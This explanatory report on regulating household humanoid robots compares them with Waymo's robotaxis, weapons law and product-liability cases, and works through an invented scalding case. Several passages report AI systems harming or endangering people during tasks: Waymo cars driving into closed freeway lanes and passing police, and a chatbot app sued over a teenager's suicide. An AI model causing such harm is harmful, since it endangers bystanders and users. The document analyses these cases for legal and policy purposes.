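Because a driverless car has no driver to license, California licenses the company. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies hold the first permit and six hold the second. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, lost its permits for driverless testing and public service after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

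A different regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether a company may charge for rides. It approved a Waymo filing in August, more than six months after the company first submitted it (CPUC, 2026).

Sierra Daily News reports that California's DMV tightened its rules in 2026, setting standards for the people who assist driverless cars remotely and requiring companies to report more data. Police can cite a driverless car for a traffic offence, and emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. No comparable rule covers the 1X employees who supervise robots doing chores in customers' homes.

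The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 9 November, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return to the freeways.

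*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that California's freeway ban covers Waymo's driverless testing as well as its public service, but that the company plans to keep testing with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in every other market too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already halted freeway rides in California once in 2026.

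The following week, on 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls under federal law, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The freeway recall followed eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, plus the three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo has no permanent fix yet, so its cars are staying off freeways.

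The other recall concerns hand signals. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The DMV acted just two days after the Burlingame incident, although nobody had been hurt in any of the closed lanes. It also left Waymo's cars on city streets. A regulator with similar powers over humanoid home robots could stop a model from carrying hot liquids but let it keep folding towels.

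But a special regime did not stop the same kind of mistake from recurring. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway works (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). NHTSA is also examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update. An overnight update can reach every machine without fixing the fault, so a regulator has to check how the machines behave afterwards. That would be harder in private homes, where no officer or passing motorist can see them.

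### What the crash figures show

Supporters of Waymo object that the freeway ban could cause deaths if passengers switch to worse drivers. In September, Waymo said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). This implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the total covers 271 million driverless miles and that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists.

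An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the roughly 50 million miles studied, that is about 64 crashes instead of 203. The motoring site Jalopnik cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

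Neither result establishes how often the cars kill people. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles on average, so human drivers would cause only about three in 271 million miles, and probably fewer at city speeds. A fleet that is safe on average, because it does very well on ordinary streets, can also still be dangerous to workers standing in a closed lane, which is a good reason to restrict one setting at a time.

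Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for humanoids. Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure for cars, and human drivers provide a benchmark. For a home robot, the nearest equivalent to miles might be hours spent moving within reach of a person. The benchmark would have to come from people doing the same chores, but their accidents, such as spilling soup or dropping a knife, usually go unrecorded. Crash reporting is therefore the part of car law that would help soonest, and a regulator could require it without first deciding what a safe humanoid looks like.

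### How governments control weapons

A military weapon goes through more checks than a car before anyone uses it, though most of those checks have little to do with protecting bystanders from defects. US law prevents a major weapons programme from entering full production until the military has tested the weapon under realistic combat conditions. An independent office in the Pentagon reports the results to Congress. Its director answers to the defence secretary, who cut the office's staff by about half in 2025.

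Lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its military reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. The lawyers consider, for instance, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target and whether it causes needless suffering. The review does not cover ordinary safety defects, such as a missile battery that catches fire in storage.

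The Pentagon has a separate policy for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The armed forces must also retest weapons after software changes.

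That last requirement would suit a humanoid better than anything in the standards for chainsaws or mowers. The rest of the directive fits home robots poorly because it is an internal instruction from an employer that buys the weapon, trains the user and can discipline both the user and the officer who gave the order. 1X's customers have none of those powers over each other, and a visitor to their home could not sue for a breach of a military policy.

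Governments also control who may buy weapons. An American company generally needs a licence from the State Department to export a weapon, and officials consider who will receive it and how they might use it. Home robots have no such restriction, and the American ban on new foreign models depends on where a robot is made rather than who buys it.

International rules are much less developed. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under UN auspices agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on limits. The talks are held under a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any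 one of them can block a deal.

The agreement has no effect on home robots. But it suggests that dangerous technology doesn't naturally attract strict rules, because governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade and the states building them want fewer restrictions. Household robots don't face that obstacle, since states have no military reason to keep them unregulated.

Civilian guns are even less tightly controlled. They were involved in about 47,000 American deaths in 2023, yet Congress has kept them outside the CPSC's authority. A 2005 federal law also protects manufacturers and dealers from most suits over crimes that other people commit with their guns. People who want to regulate robots "like weapons" presumably have the Pentagon's system in mind.

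### The helicopter hatch

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned when his aircraft crashed off the coast of Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, and a jury found in his favour. But the military's contract had called for a hatch that opened outward.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that federal law blocks a claim over the design of military equipment if three conditions hold:

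- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that nobody can sue the United States for choosing one helicopter design over another, and that a suit against the manufacturer would indirectly challenge the same choice. It added that manufacturers would pass the cost of verdicts on to the government through higher prices. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to clarify whether a reasonable jury could still have found for the family.

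This defence still defeats claims. An appeal ruling published on FindLaw concerns the crash of an Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, that killed Matthew Determan and another service member. The trial court had ruled for Boeing, Bell and Eaton without a trial because it found that the three conditions were met.

Defence procurement therefore often combines strict control before use with less liability for manufacturers afterwards. This combination works because the buyer is a government that employs its own engineers, writes the specification and accepts the risk. The government also pays benefits to injured troops and their families, whether or not a manufacturer was at fault.

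Military contractors' protection from lawsuits is narrower than they have sometimes argued. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) concerned a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked there for a subcontractor of Fluor, and Fluor was supposed to supervise him. The army found Fluor primarily responsible, and Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries when he confronted the bomber, sued the company for negligence. The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to let the suit continue, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought state courts should not judge security arrangements in a war zone.

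The majority repeated *Boyle*'s example of an air conditioner ordered by the government. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can fit any safety feature that state law requires, so an injured person can generally sue. The same applies to equipment that the government buys as a stock model. A Marine hurt by an ordinary NEO in a barracks kitchen could probably sue 1X. The company might have a defence if the Marines had insisted on a robot that keeps walking after it touches someone, and 1X had warned them of the danger.

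A family buying the same robot doesn't write its specification or have a laboratory to test it. The family cannot judge a trade-off between balance and grip strength, let alone accept the resulting risk on behalf of a visiting child. The argument in *Boyle* for reducing the maker's liability depends on a buyer that can do these things, so it doesn't apply to robots sold to households.

### When a federal rule blocks an injury claim

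A targeted rule can reduce manufacturers' liability even when that is not its purpose, as car law shows. In the United States, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Because product liability is mainly state law, a federal safety standard can sometimes defeat an injury claim.

In 1992, Alexis Geier drove her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. She was wearing her seat belt but was badly hurt, and she argued that the car was defective because it had no driver's airbag. The federal standard required manufacturers to put some form of automatic protection in at least 10% of their 1987 cars, but let them choose between airbags and other systems, such as belts that fastened themselves.

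Honda won *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) by five votes to four. Under the 1966 act, meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability, and the Supreme Court agreed that this preserves most injury claims. But the government had deliberately sought a mix of restraint systems, introduced gradually, partly because it feared a public backlash against airbags. A state rule that effectively required an airbag in every car would have obstructed that plan.

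The Court reached the opposite result in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision in a 1993 Mazda minivan. Her rear aisle seat had only a lap belt, while relatives who were wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal standard let manufacturers choose either type for that seat. The justices unanimously let the claim against Mazda proceed because the government had allowed the choice mainly to save money, not to preserve a variety of belts.

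The difference between the two cases could matter a great deal for humanoids. Suppose a federal standard requires a robot that loses power to either sit down or lock its joints, and a locked robot falls on someone. If the regulator offered the choice to compare both methods in use, the manufacturer could rely on *Geier*. If it offered the choice because sitting down costs more, *Williamson* would help the victim. The victim's claim might therefore depend on how officials explained the rule years earlier.

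Consumer safety law gives claimants somewhat firmer protection. The Consumer Product Safety Act also says that complying with a federal rule does not relieve a company of liability, and it bars companies from using the CPSC's failure to act as evidence in an injury case. A table saw manufacturer should therefore have trouble telling a jury that the agency never required a brake. In 2008, Congress barred the CPSC from using a regulation or its preamble to expand the act's effect on state law.

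Even so, the protection has gaps. The same year, the Supreme Court of Texas considered a claim by a girl whose younger brother had set fire to her dress with a BIC lighter. A CPSC standard required that at least 85% of young children in a test be unable to operate the lighter. The court held that the family could not argue that the lighter should have had a more child-resistant design, because the agency had balanced safety against cost and ease of use when it chose that standard. The family could still argue that this lighter was badly made.

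Voluntary standards do not displace claims in this way, which is one reason someone who trusts juries might prefer them to a federal robot rule. A legislature that wants both a rule and full liability can state expressly that the rule is a minimum and that courts may demand more. Manufacturers will often ask for a rule that bars courts from demanding more in return for their support.

The EU's defence is narrower. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a company is not liable if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. A maker could use this defence if a law required every humanoid to lock its joints, but not if the law merely allowed joint locking.

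### The sectors side by side

The figures and rules in this table are for the United States unless otherwise noted. "Strangers" means people who neither own the machine nor chose to use it.

| | Cars | Military weapons | Chainsaw | Robot vacuum | Household humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths | About 39,000 in 2024 | Over 100,000 worldwide in recent wars | No regular count; far fewer than cars | Few if any | None known in homes |
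| Risk to strangers | High | High, often by design | Low; mostly the user | Low, apart from filming guests | Moderate for visitors |
| Use in public space | Nearly always | Yes, in war | Sometimes | No | Rarely so far |
| User training | Test and licence | Extensive | None required at home | None | None required |
| Insurance | Compulsory in nearly every state | Governments bear most losses themselves | Not compulsory; home insurance may pay | The same | The same, unless the policy excludes robots |
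| State as buyer | Small share of sales | Main buyer | Small share | Negligible | Negligible |
| Data on failures | Police records, makers' reports, recalls | Extensive, but much of it secret | Hospital estimates and recalls | Recalls; other reports mostly confidential | Mostly in the makers' own records |

A robot vacuum has almost nothing in common with a car, and a chainsaw has little more. A chainsaw can kill, but it usually endangers the person who decided to pick it up. A humanoid robot is harder to classify because it moves without anyone holding it and can hurt people who never chose to have one, such as a guest or a cleaner. But few people are within its reach, and its owner decides who comes into the home.

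Total deaths can understate how dangerous a machine is when few are in use. The US has roughly 290 million registered vehicles and about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 of them. If household humanoids were as deadly per machine, 100,000 of them would kill about 13 people a year, a tiny number in national statistics. Few families would accept that risk from an appliance, and regulators would be wrong to wait for death totals like those on US roads in 1966.

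### What would have to change for the car model to fit

The biggest change would come if humanoids regularly left the house. A robot that walks a dog or collects a parcel shares the pavement, which a public authority manages, with people who have not agreed to be near it. Some American states already regulate delivery robots on this basis. Virginia passed the first such law in 2017. Pennsylvania limits the robots to 550 lb and, in pedestrian areas, 12 miles an hour, and requires $100,000 of insurance. Extending laws like these to humanoids in public places would be simpler than creating a licence for those that stay at home.

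Compulsory insurance would also make sense for home robots if home insurers began to exclude them. A broken hip can cost more than many owners could pay, and a start-up that made the robot may no longer exist. But an ordinary home policy may well cover an owner's carelessness with a humanoid, as it might with a ladder, so a legislature should find out whether victims are going unpaid before requiring insurance.

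Testing owners would help only if their skill affected the danger. Their skill has little effect when software controls the robot, but NEO's owner can also pilot it with a virtual-reality headset, and a clumsy pilot near a toddler is dangerous in much the same way as a clumsy driver. Requiring a short training session before the headset controls unlock would remove most of that risk without a government examiner. For employees who pilot robots in other people's homes, California's standards for remote driving staff are a closer model.

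Some of the rules for self-driving cars would be useful even if humanoids never went outdoors. A regulator could require makers to report serious falls and collisions within days, along with the hours their robots had worked, and could publish the rates. It could also be given the power to suspend a single risky task, as the DMV suspended Waymo's driving on one kind of road. The DMV could act quickly because Waymo needs a permit to operate. An American company needs no safety permit to sell a humanoid, so the CPSC would usually have to negotiate a recall instead.

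## Whether an injured person could prove a claim, and against whom

A recall can protect other households, but anyone a robot has already injured needs compensation. Whether general law is good enough depends partly on how a claim for compensation would work in practice, so this section follows one from the accident to the payment.

### A pan of hot water

In this invented case, a family in California owns a 30 kg humanoid robot that has carried pans from the stove to the sink for six months without trouble. One night its manufacturer installs an update that changes how the hands adjust their grip. The next afternoon, the robot drops a pan of hot water and scalds a four-year-old guest, who needs a skin graft. The owner is in the next room and nobody is piloting the robot. The manufacturer licenses the robot's AI model from another company.

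Suppose the child's losses come to $400,000, of which $150,000 is for treatment and future surgery and $250,000 is for pain and scarring.

Some manufacturers have tried to prevent this accident. 1X has restricted its robots' handling of heavy, sharp or hot objects, according to Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026). The restriction would be useful evidence against a competitor without one, because it suggests that a safer design was feasible.

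### The claim in California

A parent would sue on the child's behalf, probably in both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability is awkward because the robot worked properly when it was sold. The child's lawyer could argue that the robot was defective from the start because nothing stopped it from carrying hot water near people, or that the update was itself a defective product. Courts have rarely considered either argument in a case about a home robot.

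A negligence claim avoids the timing problem. American law rarely requires a company to improve a product it has already sold, but a company that chooses to send an update must take reasonable care with it. The lawyer would ask whether engineers tested the new grip with wet and heavy pans, whether they tried it on a few robots before sending it to all of them, and how quickly they could reverse the change.

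The child could also point to the old software as an alternative design. Keeping it would have cost nothing extra, and the robot had carried pans safely with it for six months. The manufacturer's best reply would be that the update fixed a worse danger, such as a grip strong enough to break a finger, and the jury would then have to weigh that danger against the risk of burns.

The child must also prove what caused the drop. The manufacturer may suggest that the child ran into the robot's legs, that the handle was greasy or that the owner had damaged a finger joint. The robot's records could settle this, and the manufacturer holds most of them. Ian Stewart, the litigator who wrote about home robots for CLM, says a claimant would need the decision logs, the sensor data from the time of the accident, the exact version of the AI model that was running, and experts to interpret them.

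These records may no longer exist by the time the child has sued and can demand them. In federal court, a judge can punish a company for losing electronic evidence only if the company should have kept it because it expected a lawsuit. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the records were bad for the company, require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A robot that automatically deletes its video after a week may therefore destroy the best evidence without anyone breaking a rule. California usually gives an injured child until the age of 20 to sue, but a lawyer's letter asking the company to preserve the logs should go out within days.

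Cost may be a bigger obstacle than the law. If the lawyer takes a third of the $400,000 and the experts cost $100,000, the child keeps about $167,000. If the burn had healed in two weeks and the claim were worth only $20,000, the experts would cost five times that, and few lawyers would take the case. Liability law therefore gives a manufacturer much less reason to prevent the many small burns than the occasional severe one, unless claimants can share the cost of experts in a joint case.

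### The Tesla verdict

The largest so far of the Autopilot cases to which Stewart compares home robot claims is *Benavides v. Tesla*. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

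In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had declined to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

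The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more safety features: one that stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was unsuited to, one that used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and one that braked for obstacles outside the car's lane. These details come from the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal.

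The Chamber objects that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's own controls, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that ordinary buyers did not expect the missing features, and that braking for objects beside the road can make a car stop for no reason. Florida law also judges a product by the knowledge available when the company made it. The Chamber fears that if offering one safety feature obliges a company to add others, companies will stop offering new ones.

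That last argument has some force, but the claim about industry practice is weaker than it sounds, because Cadillac had since 2017 sold a car whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. The jury also heard Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot. Tesla complained that letting the jury hear them was unfair, but the trial judge, Beth Bloom, disagreed.

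Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would bring the punitive award down to $127.8 million, and Tesla would still owe about $170 million in all.

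The evidence in the case may matter more for home robots than the size of the award. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find important crash data. An expert they hired recovered the data from the car's own computer, The Washington Post reported in 2025. Tesla denied hiding anything. Families with a $20,000 burn claim will not be able to afford such an expert.

*Benavides* shows that a manufacturer can be liable even if the user was mostly to blame. That does not mean such claims usually succeed, since Tesla won two Autopilot trials before California juries in 2023. The *Benavides* verdict also came more than six years after the crash.

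### The same accident in Germany

If the accident happened in Germany, the child would have a somewhat easier case under the revised Product Liability Directive, provided the robot reached the market after 8 December 2026. Covington (2025) expects the directive to increase the number of claims.

| What the child has to establish | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The update counts | Uncertain in strict liability; yes in negligence | Yes, because the manufacturer still controlled the software |
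| The robot was defective | Consumer expectations or risk-utility; the manufacturer has the burden of proving that the benefits outweighed the risks | Less safe than people are entitled to expect, with help from presumptions |
| The company must hand over its logs | Yes, after the child sues | Yes, if the claim is plausible and the request is proportionate |
| Weakest point | Missing logs and the cost of experts | Showing that the drop was an obvious malfunction |

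The most helpful presumption covers an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If the robot was carrying a pan to the sink and opened its hand halfway there with nobody near it, the court should presume a defect. The manufacturer would then have to use its own logs to prove that something else caused the fall. But if the pan fell because a running child hit the robot's knees, that may not be an obvious malfunction, since an adult might have dropped it too.

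If the court rejects that presumption, the child can still rely on the one that applies when proof is excessively difficult. The manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge available at the time, but that defence would be weak if an afternoon of tests with wet pans would have revealed it.

Deleted logs are a problem here too. The presumption against a company that withholds evidence may not help, because a company that deleted its logs under an ordinary retention schedule has nothing to disclose. The child's lawyer could argue that the missing logs make proof excessively difficult, but would still need to show that a defect was likely.

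The child's health insurer would pay for the treatment and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. German courts award far less for pain than American juries do, and no punitive damages. The losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs, up to set amounts, which makes a strong small claim more worthwhile than in California and a weak one riskier.

### The company that supplied the AI model

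The robot's manufacturer is the obvious defendant, and it can't avoid liability by blaming the AI model it bought. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, decided by New York's highest court in 1916, a car collapsed because the wood in one of its wheels was rotten. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but the court held Buick responsible because a reasonable inspection would have found the flaw. The court also held that Buick owed the driver a duty of care even though he had bought the car from a dealer.

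Under the same principle, the model's developer owes a duty of care to anyone its carelessness could foreseeably hurt. The extent of that duty depends on what the developer knew. A company that sells a model for controlling robot hands can foresee burns and crushed fingers, but one that sells a general language model and forbids customers to put it in machines has a much better argument that it could not have foreseen such injuries.

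Reasonable care would probably require a developer to test each new version on the tasks its customers use it for, tell them about known failures, and warn them quickly when it learns of new ones. It would not require a model that never makes mistakes. If the developer told the robot company that its model often misjudged wet handles, and the robot company released the update anyway, the robot company would bear most of the blame.

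American strict liability law protects suppliers of sound components. Someone who sells an ordinary valve isn't liable because the buyer built it into a dangerous boiler. The Restatement (Third) reasons that every supplier would otherwise have to employ experts to check its customers' designs. A supplier is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

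These invented arrangements show how the rule might apply.

| What the model's supplier did | Likely position in strict liability |
|---|---|
| Sold a general model, which the robot company trained for kitchen work by itself | Protected, unless the model was defective |
| Sent out a version with a fault that makes it misjudge distances | Liable if the fault caused the drop |
| Trained the model on this robot's hands and helped to choose its grip settings | Liable if that integration made the robot defective |
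| Built the model to the robot company's detailed specification and took no other part | Usually protected |

It is hard to say when a general model is defective. A valve can be judged against its pressure rating, but a model that picks up objects correctly 99% of the time may be excellent for folding towels and terrible for carrying boiling water. An AI company's participation in integrating the model into a robot is easier to prove, since emails and shared test results will show who worked on it. AI companies that send engineers to help their customers may therefore lose some of their protection from liability.

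The European directive applies the same idea more narrowly. The maker of a defective component is not liable if the robot's defect came from the robot's design or from the robot manufacturer's instructions.

### When a court treated an app as a product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first American cases to test these rules on an AI developer. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's chatbot app. Garcia also sued Google, where the app's founders had worked on the technology behind it.

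The companies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of it continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia could also pursue Google as a component supplier, because she had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

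The ruling has limited weight. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow her. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning.

A robot is already a product, so *Garcia* would add little to the scalded child's case against the manufacturer. It would help more against the model's supplier, which might otherwise argue that it provided only a service or information. The free speech arguments that complicated *Garcia* should matter much less when the harm comes from a falling pan.

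### The person operating the robot remotely

If an employee of the manufacturer was supervising the chore through a headset and carelessly let go of the pan, the child has a simple negligence claim against the employer and needn't prove anything about neural networks. The claim is more complicated if the operator works for an outside contractor. The child would probably sue the contractor too, and argue that the manufacturer had trained the operator badly or given them a slow connection.

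Companies may be tempted to blame operators for a machine's failures, even though people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, calls an operator who takes this blame a "liability sponge". It gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show.

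An injured child loses little from this as long as the operator and the software belong to the same company. But if the software handed control to the operator half a second before the pan dropped, too late for the operator to react, the fault is probably in the design of the handover. Proving that would require logs that record exactly when control changed hands.

In Germany, if the directive turns out not to cover human operators, the child could still sue the operator's employer under ordinary negligence law, but without the directive's presumptions.

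### Importers, shops and marketplaces

A local seller matters most when the manufacturer is bankrupt or abroad. Robert Nicastro lost four fingers in New Jersey in a metal-cutting machine made by a British company, which had sold its machines in the United States through a distributor in Ohio. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over the manufacturer because it had not aimed its business at that state. A family injured by a cheap imported humanoid might likewise be unable to sue its manufacturer in their home state, though a company that ships robots directly to buyers there is much easier to sue.

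American courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are liable for defective products that other companies sell through them. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded, although another company had sold it through the site. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and sent the package. The highest courts of Ohio and Texas reached the opposite result under their own states' laws. The scalded child might therefore be able to sue a marketplace in California but not in Ohio.

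The directive deals with this more neatly by making an importer or another business in the EU liable for a foreign manufacturer's defective products, but the family may find only a tiny importer with no money.

### The owner

The owner is liable in negligence for careless use, such as piloting the robot near a small child while it carries hot water. Ignoring a warning or leaving a safety setting off might also be careless. According to The Robot Report, 1X has promised "no go" zones that NEO will never enter, and a lawyer would ask why the kitchen was not one of them while children were visiting. But an owner who reasonably relied on a robot that had carried pans safely for six months may have done nothing wrong.

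Many states treat children under about seven as incapable of negligence, so the manufacturer probably could not reduce the award by blaming the child for running. French law is stricter on owners. Anyone in charge of an object can be liable for the harm it causes even if they were not careless, so a French host might have to pay for harm from robot behaviour they did not expect.

If the jury blames the manufacturer for 70% of the accident and the owner for 30%, the amount the child can collect from the manufacturer depends on where the accident happened. The table uses the same $400,000 for every location.

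| Place | Rule | Most the child can collect from the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| California | Each defendant can owe all the financial losses, but only its own share of the award for pain | $150,000 + 70% of $250,000 = $325,000 |
| Florida | Each defendant generally owes only its own share | 70% of $400,000 = $280,000 |
| Germany | The manufacturer owes everything and can then ask the owner to contribute | $400,000 |

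If the owner has no money or insurance, the child loses $75,000 in California, $120,000 in Florida and nothing in Germany. A company owes less if it persuades a Florida jury to blame the owner, which is why much of the argument in these cases is about users.

### What the buyer agrees to

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit the company's liability to the $200 deposit, even if it was negligent. They state that the published specifications are only a general illustration and not a promise. Disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, and the terms contain no arbitration clause. Buyers must accept separate terms of sale when they pay for the robot.

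The $200 limit could matter to a customer whose order goes wrong, but it would do little to limit a claim by the scalded child, who never agreed to it. It would probably not defeat an injured owner's claim either. Since *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), California's courts have refused to let a seller's contract limit its strict liability for injuries. American sales law also presumes that it is unfair to exclude compensation for injuries from consumer goods, and the European directive bans such terms outright. 1X's terms apply only as far as the law permits.

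Federal law generally requires courts to enforce arbitration clauses, so an injured owner who agreed to one might have to argue the case in private before an arbitrator, without a jury. Other families would then learn less about the robot's failures. The clause usually would not bind a guest, and courts disagree about whether parents can bind their children.

Consent to remote operation also has limits. An owner's agreement to let a 1X employee see the kitchen through the robot's cameras does not excuse the employee for carelessly dropping a pan, or give a guest's consent to being filmed.

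Companies that sell robots to professionals go much further. Hello Robot's *Terms of Sale* for its Stretch 4, a research robot that is not for use in homes, call the machine "potentially dangerous" and reject all responsibility for injuries. They also require arbitration of disputes, limit the company's liability to the robot's price, and make buyers reimburse the company for losses that result from the buyers' own acts. If a household robot came with a reimbursement clause like that, an injured guest might win a claim against the manufacturer, which could then try to recover the money from the guest's host. Few families would want to fight the clause in court, although a court might well refuse to enforce it against a consumer.

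Other manufacturers try to keep children away from their robots altogether. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) state that its four-legged robot isn't intended for use in homes or near children. Unitree gives a similar warning for its robot dogs and extends it to pregnant, elderly and disabled people. The company also tells buyers of its R1 humanoid to keep the robot a safe distance from people. *Varnostna Navodila Unitree Humanoids*, a safety sheet from the reseller Legit, recommends at least a metre.

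Warnings to stay a metre away from a robot are reasonable for a laboratory machine but close to useless for one that a company markets to families, because people cannot keep that distance while the robot helps them load a dishwasher. A court would probably find that the company could foresee children in the house.

### Who is insured

An injured person who proves a claim may still recover little if the defendant cannot pay. An American home insurance policy usually covers the owner's liability if a guest gets hurt, and often pays the first few thousand dollars of a guest's medical bills regardless of fault. Many policies cap liability coverage at $100,000 to $300,000. If the owner owed the child $120,000 and had a $100,000 policy, the owner would have to pay the remaining $20,000 personally.

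These policies usually exclude injuries to members of the household. If the robot had scalded the owner's child, the owner's liability insurer would not pay, and the claim against the manufacturer would matter even more. Standard policies also exclude many accidents with self-propelled vehicles, except those involving vehicles used only to service the home. That wording suits a ride-on mower, but a court might have to decide whether it applies to a humanoid.

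The manufacturer's insurance may have gaps too. Stewart warns that product liability policies were not written for machines that keep learning after sale, and that most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. If a hacker or a corrupted update caused the robot to drop the pan, the company's two insurers might each say the other should pay. Insurers call this uncertainty "silent AI" because the policy neither includes nor excludes the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to business liability policies. These could apply to a robot that uses a generative model to plan its chores.

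Actuarial Post's *Insuring Physical AI* gives the example of a humanoid robot that drops a box on a contractor in a warehouse. The manufacturer, the software developer, the operator and the maintenance company might all be liable, each with a different kind of insurance. Having several defendants gives the victim more chances of being paid, but it also means more lawyers and a longer case.

Insurers could do some of a regulator's work. An insurer that has to pay when a robot burns someone has good reason to ask for test results before it covers a robot company, and to charge more if there are none. But insurers need accident data to set prices, and hardly any exist for household humanoids. A start-up may also buy too little cover, since it generally does not have to buy any.

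### Whether learned behaviour defeats the claim

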